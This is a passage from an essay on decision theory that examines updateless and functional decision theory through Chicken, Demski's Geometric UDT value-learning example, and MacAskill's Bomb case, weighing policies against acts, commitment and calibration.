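Macé and colleagues consider another way a prior can be bad, which is by leaving something out. They use a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while he dares, and nothing if she dares while he swerves. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves.

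Suppose there is a chance c that he is crazy and will dare whatever Alice does. With a policy of always daring, she loses 10c on average, and with a policy of swerving whenever he dares, she loses 1, so she should always dare only if c is below 10%. But Alice doesn't think of this possibility until he dares.

A closed-minded follower of UDT keeps to her original policy and dares. An open-minded one asks what probability she should have given at the start to the other driver being crazy, if she had thought of it, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If she decides on 50%, she swerves. She has only corrected her prior, and still doesn't treat his daring as evidence about what he is like.

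A sane driver can exploit this. If he knows she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he dares in order to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always avoid such exploitation and always follow the best policy under the revised prior. They would accept the exploitation. With c at 50%, the alternative is to lose 5 on average to avoid losing 1.

A popular rule for repairing a prior is that new possibilities shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief revision for growing awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't require this in general, and that the distinction between an agent's old and new commitments becomes blurred. Alice therefore can't simply recover what she would have thought at the start. She has to judge it using what she knows now, which can bring back the updating that UDT was supposed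 to avoid.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto doubts that any version of updatelessness escapes a basic trade-off. Every fact an agent learns may help it act well, but acting on the fact can also make it lose the benefits of a fixed policy. The agent might try to learn everything and then decide which facts to use. But if that decision depends on what it has learned, others can influence the decision by controlling what the agent learns, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a fixed policy.

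Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they will get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate. For example, two players of Chicken who each rush to commit before learning anything about the other may both commit to not swerving. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent machines would be clever enough to avoid such outcomes. Soto is less sure, because each machine would be facing others that had become just as complex.

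The newest detailed proposal, Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), develops his idea of bargaining. Demski considers an AI system that has to learn what people value. It assigns a probability of one half to their valuing rainbows and one half to their valuing puppies, and it will soon find out which is true. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If people care only about their own universe, a follower of UDT makes whatever they turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average.

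But suppose people care just as much about what the system would have done in the other universe. Making rainbows in both is then worth 200 half the time, an average of 100, while making what people value in each still averages 95. So a system that follows UDT makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Demski proposes treating the choice as a bargain between the two hypotheses about human values. By default, the system does what an agent that updates would do. It departs from this only for a policy that is at least as good under every hypothesis, and among such policies it picks the one with the largest product of gains. Here no bargain is possible because any extra rainbows mean fewer puppies, so the system makes puppies for people who want puppies. One commenter objected that if people really do care equally about both universes, making rainbows everywhere is the right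 answer. Demski replied that his rule is better by people's true values, whatever those are. This is true compared with updating, since his rule can never do worse, but not compared with UDT. If people do value rainbows, his rule gives them 100 and UDT gives them 200.

He acknowledges that the method fails if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, because nothing can then benefit both and the product of gains is always zero. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes the general aim as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

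Under his rule, whether the player pays in Nesov's game depends on what counts as a separate hypothesis. If heads and tails each have their own representative, the one for tails would lose $100 and get nothing in return, so it rejects the deal and the player refuses to pay. If a single hypothesis covers the whole toss, its representative gains $4,950 on average from a policy of paying, so the player pays.

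## A policy that kills once in a trillion trillion cases

Nesov's player loses only $100 by acting on the policy that looked best before the coin landed. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case called Bomb in which acting on the best policy kills the agent.

A woman must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to predict which box she would take. He put a bomb in the left-hand box if he expected her to take the right-hand one, and left it empty if he expected her to take the left-hand one. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. He wrote in a note that he expected her to take the right-hand box.

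She is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect. Followers of CDT and EDT go right, but MacAskill argues that a follower of FDT goes left.

### What the two policies cost

Suppose the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb, and let D be the loss in dollars if she burns to death. If her policy is to go left, she almost always finds the left-hand box empty and takes it for free, but once in 10²⁴ cases she finds a bomb in it and takes the box anyway, so her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × D. If her policy is to go right when she sees a bomb, she almost always sees one and pays $100. Going left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, which is roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years.

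The driver in the seat belt example valued her life at $10 million. At that value, a policy of going left saves $100 and adds a risk of death equivalent to a loss of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. At the death rate used in that example, driving without a seat belt for less than a hundredth of the width of an atom carries the same risk.

Going left is the better policy only if the predictor is extremely accurate. If D is $10 million, he must be wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. Against a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time, going left costs $1,000 on average, so a follower of UDT goes right.

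Once she can see the bomb, his accuracy no longer affects what she stands to gain or lose. Going left would save her $100 but burn her to death.

Seeing a bomb is rare for someone who would go left but almost certain for someone who would go right. If we use the old probability of seeing a bomb, the direct effect of switching from right to left is about −$9,999,900, because she would now die in a situation she is nearly sure to be in. The indirect effect is a gain of about $10 million, because the switch makes that situation almost impossible. Together, the two effects give a net gain of about $100, which is the money she saves by going left.

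### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill's objection to going left is based on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. Even if nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world, MacAskill thinks a very similar principle would cover near-certainty.

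Several commenters objected that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out too much. Parfit's traveller is certain that he is home, so under the principle he keeps the reward, and a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. Commenters also described a coin bet that works like Nesov's game, with $2 for a win and $1 for a loss. Someone who follows the principle would refuse to pay the $1 after losing, so she would never be given the $2 after winning.

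These examples show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, which a defender of CDT already accepts. But the traveller's payment passes Gauthier's later test, while going left fails it, as retaliation does, because without that policy the agent would have paid $100 and lived. Someone can therefore reject Guaranteed Payoffs, think that the traveller should pay, and still go right.

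### Whether rarity is a defence

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that someone who would go left virtually never ends up facing a bomb. It quotes a forum user, Vaniver, who compared MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, compared the objection to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

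Both comparisons are good defences of the policy, but the passengers couldn't see the crash coming when they boarded. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who notices that the plane has only one wing and boards anyway because flying is nearly always safe. Nobody should do that, since checking the wings first makes flying safer and has no downside. In Bomb, though, a policy of looking first and avoiding the bomb costs $100 almost every time.

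So the defence depends on the forecast as well as the rarity. Rarity keeps the expected harm of going left small, but the policy is worth having because the predictor responds to it. Suppose instead that a manufacturing fault, unconnected with any forecast, put a bomb in the left-hand box once in 10²⁴ cases. Going left regardless would be just as unlikely to kill her, but followers of all four decision theories would avoid a bomb they could see.

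Another commenter suspected that Bomb relies on people's poor intuitions about tiny chances of horrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Going left is then the better policy as long as the predictor is wrong less than about 9% of the time. Losing $1,000 to save $100 is much less shocking than burning to death, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so the change doesn't answer the objection.

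### Scoring a procedure over all cases

Defenders of FDT want to judge a decision procedure by how well agents who use it do overall. Of 10²⁴ agents who would go left, about one burns to death and the others save $100 each.

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle what this score measures. They sometimes seem to mean utility over a lifetime, sometimes the average result if the dilemma were repeated, and sometimes the result in worlds other than the agent's own. He adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope his child followed some other theory. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that someone could invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory, and that only fair problems should count. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair, roughly, if the outcome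 depends on the agent's behaviour and not on the theory behind it. The restriction seems reasonable, but it doesn't exclude Bomb, because the predictor responds only to which box the agent would take.

Demski suggested a more exact score, expected utility under the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill answered with an example. Someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He argued that, by her prior, she should choose avocado, which is absurd.

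Demski pointed out that the score applies to policies. If she first thought she had a 60% chance of preferring avocado, a policy of always choosing avocado gives her the sandwich she prefers 60% of the time, but a policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like gives it to her every time. A follower of UDT who learns she prefers hummus therefore eats hummus. MacAskill's example fails because nobody predicts which sandwich she will choose, so she loses nothing by acting on what she has learned.

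This makes the score coherent, but it doesn't show that someone already looking at a bomb should follow it. If she is the last person in the universe, the other agents who save $100 don't exist. Their savings count only if she cares how things would have gone in cases that didn't happen. Paying Omega after tails requires the same concern.

### What the simulated agent saw

MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor showed the simulated agent, and some commenters thought this left the case underdefined. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box, she would take it. In that case, the best policy is to take the left-hand box if it is empty and the right-hand box if the left one holds a bomb. An agent with this policy sees a bomb only if the predictor errs, and she then pays $100 and lives. The policy costs 10⁻²² dollars on average, and followers of all four theories agree on it.

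If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Someone who would go left is almost certainly the simulation, because real agents of that kind almost never see a bomb. Someone who would go right has about an even chance of being real. Suppose that both follow CDT and care about the person outside the simulation as much as about themselves. Each then has a good reason to do what she expects to do. The agent who expects to go left should think that going left will almost certainly keep the bomb out of the real box. The agent who expects to go right should think that going left carries about a 50% chance of burning to death, which isn't worth risking to save someone $100.

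One commenter noted that an agent who cares only about herself should go right, because going right saves her life if she is real, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. The commenter thought UDT couldn't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent.

A later version of Bomb avoids the ambiguity by leaving out any mention of a simulation and saying that the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb. The theories still disagree about this version.

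She might also doubt what she has been told about the predictor. He could have been a fraud who put bombs in half the boxes at random. If D is $10 million, going left is the better policy only if she thinks the chance of this is below about one in 50,000. Few people could be so sure of a dead stranger's abilities, so in practice a follower of UDT would probably go right. Bomb is a problem for UDT only because MacAskill stipulates that she has no such doubts.

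### When a forecast depends on the same procedure

A follower of FDT goes left because the predictor's forecast depended on her decision procedure. MacAskill points out that most forecasts don't work this way. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT then seems to imply taking both boxes, although the intuitive case for taking one doesn't depend on how the predictor made his forecast.

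*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result, on the grounds that a participant's decision procedure doesn't influence a forecast based on nationality. By the same reasoning, a follower of FDT would take the right-hand box in Bomb if the predictor had looked only at her passport.

The theory therefore needs an account of when two things depend on the same procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of a person who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The prediction matches the calculator's output because both depend on addition.

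MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators do the same sums if people there read the sign in the opposite way, but the foreign one gives the negative of every answer if they read it as we do. He concludes that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on interpretation, and so does whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both machines do the addition and the foreign one then changes the sign, so they share a function however anyone reads the display.

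That may deal with the calculators, but the theory also needs an account of what else would be different if a procedure gave an output other than its actual one. Demski conceded that this is a serious unsolved problem, though he thinks other decision theories face it too. UDT avoids most of the difficulty in Bomb because it requires only the probability of a bomb under each policy.

MacAskill also objects that if a simple physical cause gradually became more like a predictor, a follower of FDT would have to switch from taking two boxes to taking one at some arbitrary point. This objection is weaker because, as one commenter noted, someone choosing the cheaper of two hotels will also switch abruptly when a one-cent change in price makes the other one cheaper.

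### Separate questions about acts and policies

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT by applying CDT to more than acts. On what he calls global CDT, the right act, character, rule or disposition is the one with the best expected consequences. He compares this to chess, where checkmate decides who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate.

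On this view, she should go right when she faces the bomb. A disposition to go left may still be the right one to have, if she could have acquired it before the predictor made his forecast. These verdicts are compatible because one is about an act and the other is about a disposition. Lewis similarly distinguished forming an intention to retaliate from retaliating.

The forum writer who described paying Omega as cooperation with a past self has proposed treating FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a decision theory. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study when people should bind their later selves to irrational ones. An agent would make one general commitment to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In the writer's retelling of Bomb, the agent panics, weeps and reaches for the right-hand box, but takes the left-hand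 one because she can't bring herself to betray her past self.

This makes it easier to imagine a person going left, though the writer admits that whether anyone could do it is an empirical question. It also changes the case, because if loyalty to her past self matters more to her than her life, she is no longer dying just to save $100, and a follower of CDT with the same values would go left too. If it matters less than her life, she still needs a reason to keep the commitment.

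### Demski's case against the compromise

Demski (2026), in *Coherent care*, argues that acts and policies can't be separated so neatly. On the usual view, a decision problem consists of an agent's beliefs and values at one moment and the acts open to her, and she uses a decision theory for advice. Demski prefers to think like a designer, who puts a decision procedure into a decision problem to see what happens. The problem can involve asking the procedure what it would do in several situations, including imaginary ones.

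Some problems can't arise for some procedures. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, smoking itself is harmless, and the agent would enjoy it. A follower of CDT smokes. But if everyone followed CDT and enjoyed smoking, everyone would smoke with or without the condition, so smoking would not be correlated with cancer and the problem's statistics would be false. Demski thinks it is unfair to fault a procedure for results that come from giving agents false beliefs. He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives agents match what happens when they use that procedure.

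His other example is a transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The small box always contains money, say $1,000. Omega predicts what the agent would do if she saw the large box full, and fills it, say with $1 million, only if she would then leave the small box. Demski states that she sees a full box, but then discusses an agent who sees an empty one. A reader objected that an agent who sees an empty large box should obviously take the small one, since Omega's prediction wasn't about that situation.

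The differences between versions of the problem change which policy is best, though Demski thinks they matter little. The table assumes that Omega never makes a mistake.

| Policy | Omega checks what she would do on seeing the large box full | Omega checks what she would do on seeing it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave it only if the large box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
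| Leave it only if the large box is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Always take it | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If Omega checks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, as in Demski's statement, the problem works like Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent gives up $1,000, and she has $1 million in front of her because she is someone who would give it up. Followers of CDT and EDT never see a full box.

If Omega checks the empty box, the problem works like Bomb. The best policy is to walk away with nothing if you see that the large box is empty, and an agent with that policy never sees an empty large box. Someone could reasonably accept UDT's answer when Omega checks the full box and reject it when he checks the empty one, because the agent who makes the sacrifice also gets the money only in the full-box version.

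Demski gives two definitions of calibration. The first requires the agent's beliefs to match how often things really happen when she makes a given observation, so Omega may imagine her looking at a full box that doesn't exist. The second also counts the imagined cases, so an agent who sees a full box has to allow for the chance that Omega is only imagining her. The second definition suits agents who update. Demski prefers the first because he thinks it covers more problems, though he isn't sure.

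By Demski's preferred definition, Bomb is calibrated for a follower of UDT. She sees a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, and when she does, she is right about what is in the box. If the predictor were perfect, she could never see a bomb, and it would be unfair to blame UDT for what she would do if she saw one. But MacAskill gave the predictor an error rate, so very rarely she does see one, and going left kills her. The definition therefore supports going left only if we also assume that we should judge procedures by their average results, which is a large part of what MacAskill disputes.

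Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of choices with a shared purpose, much as an animal is a collection of parts that work together. Good advice should therefore not set an agent's choices against each other. Global CDT seems to set them against each other, because it recommends a disposition to go left and then recommends acting against it.

This complaint is fair, but it may not rule out going right. Under one test Demski considers, an agent's choices conflict if another procedure would be better from the standpoint of at least one of them and worse from none. Going right passes this test because going left is much worse from the standpoint of the agent facing the bomb. Demski also allows an agent to refuse to pay Omega after tails if what it wants is utility in the real world, though he says he hasn't fully worked out this part of his view. An agent with the same attitude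 could refuse to take the bomb.

He admits that UDT's need for a prior is a real drawback. A decision problem doesn't supply one, so the procedure must include its own, and no single procedure is best for every problem. Followers of CDT and EDT need only their present beliefs, though for CDT these must include beliefs about causes. Suppose two followers of UDT value their lives at $10 million, face identical bombs, and now have the same beliefs about what is in the boxes. The one who originally thought the predictor was wrong once in 10,000 cases pays $100, while the one who originally thought it was wrong once in 10²⁴ cases burns to death.

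Demski also admits that calibration isn't always realistic, because people can be badly mistaken about their circumstances and some ways of learning never correct the mistake. Lewis thought decision theory should advise partly rational people too, including those who don't know themselves well. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in such flaws, and that agents should learn about their own behaviour over time. He eventually wants to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

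### Making the commitment and keeping it

Before the predictor makes his forecast, an agent who trusts his accuracy should be willing to pay nearly $100 to bind herself to going left. Followers of all four theories agree on this, just as they would agree on committing in advance to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so Bomb is not an objection to making the commitment.

If she sees the bomb and still has a choice, MacAskill's answer seems right for anyone who cares only about what actually happens. Going right saves her life, and nobody will ever lose the $100 it would have cost her in other cases.

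But she can't plan to get the benefit of the commitment and then break it. If she would go right when she saw a bomb, then her policy is to go right, even if she has told herself otherwise, and the predictor almost certainly foresaw it. She will nearly always find a bomb and pay $100. Being someone who would save her own life costs her that $100, and an agent who thought there was even a one-in-10,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud should be glad to pay it.
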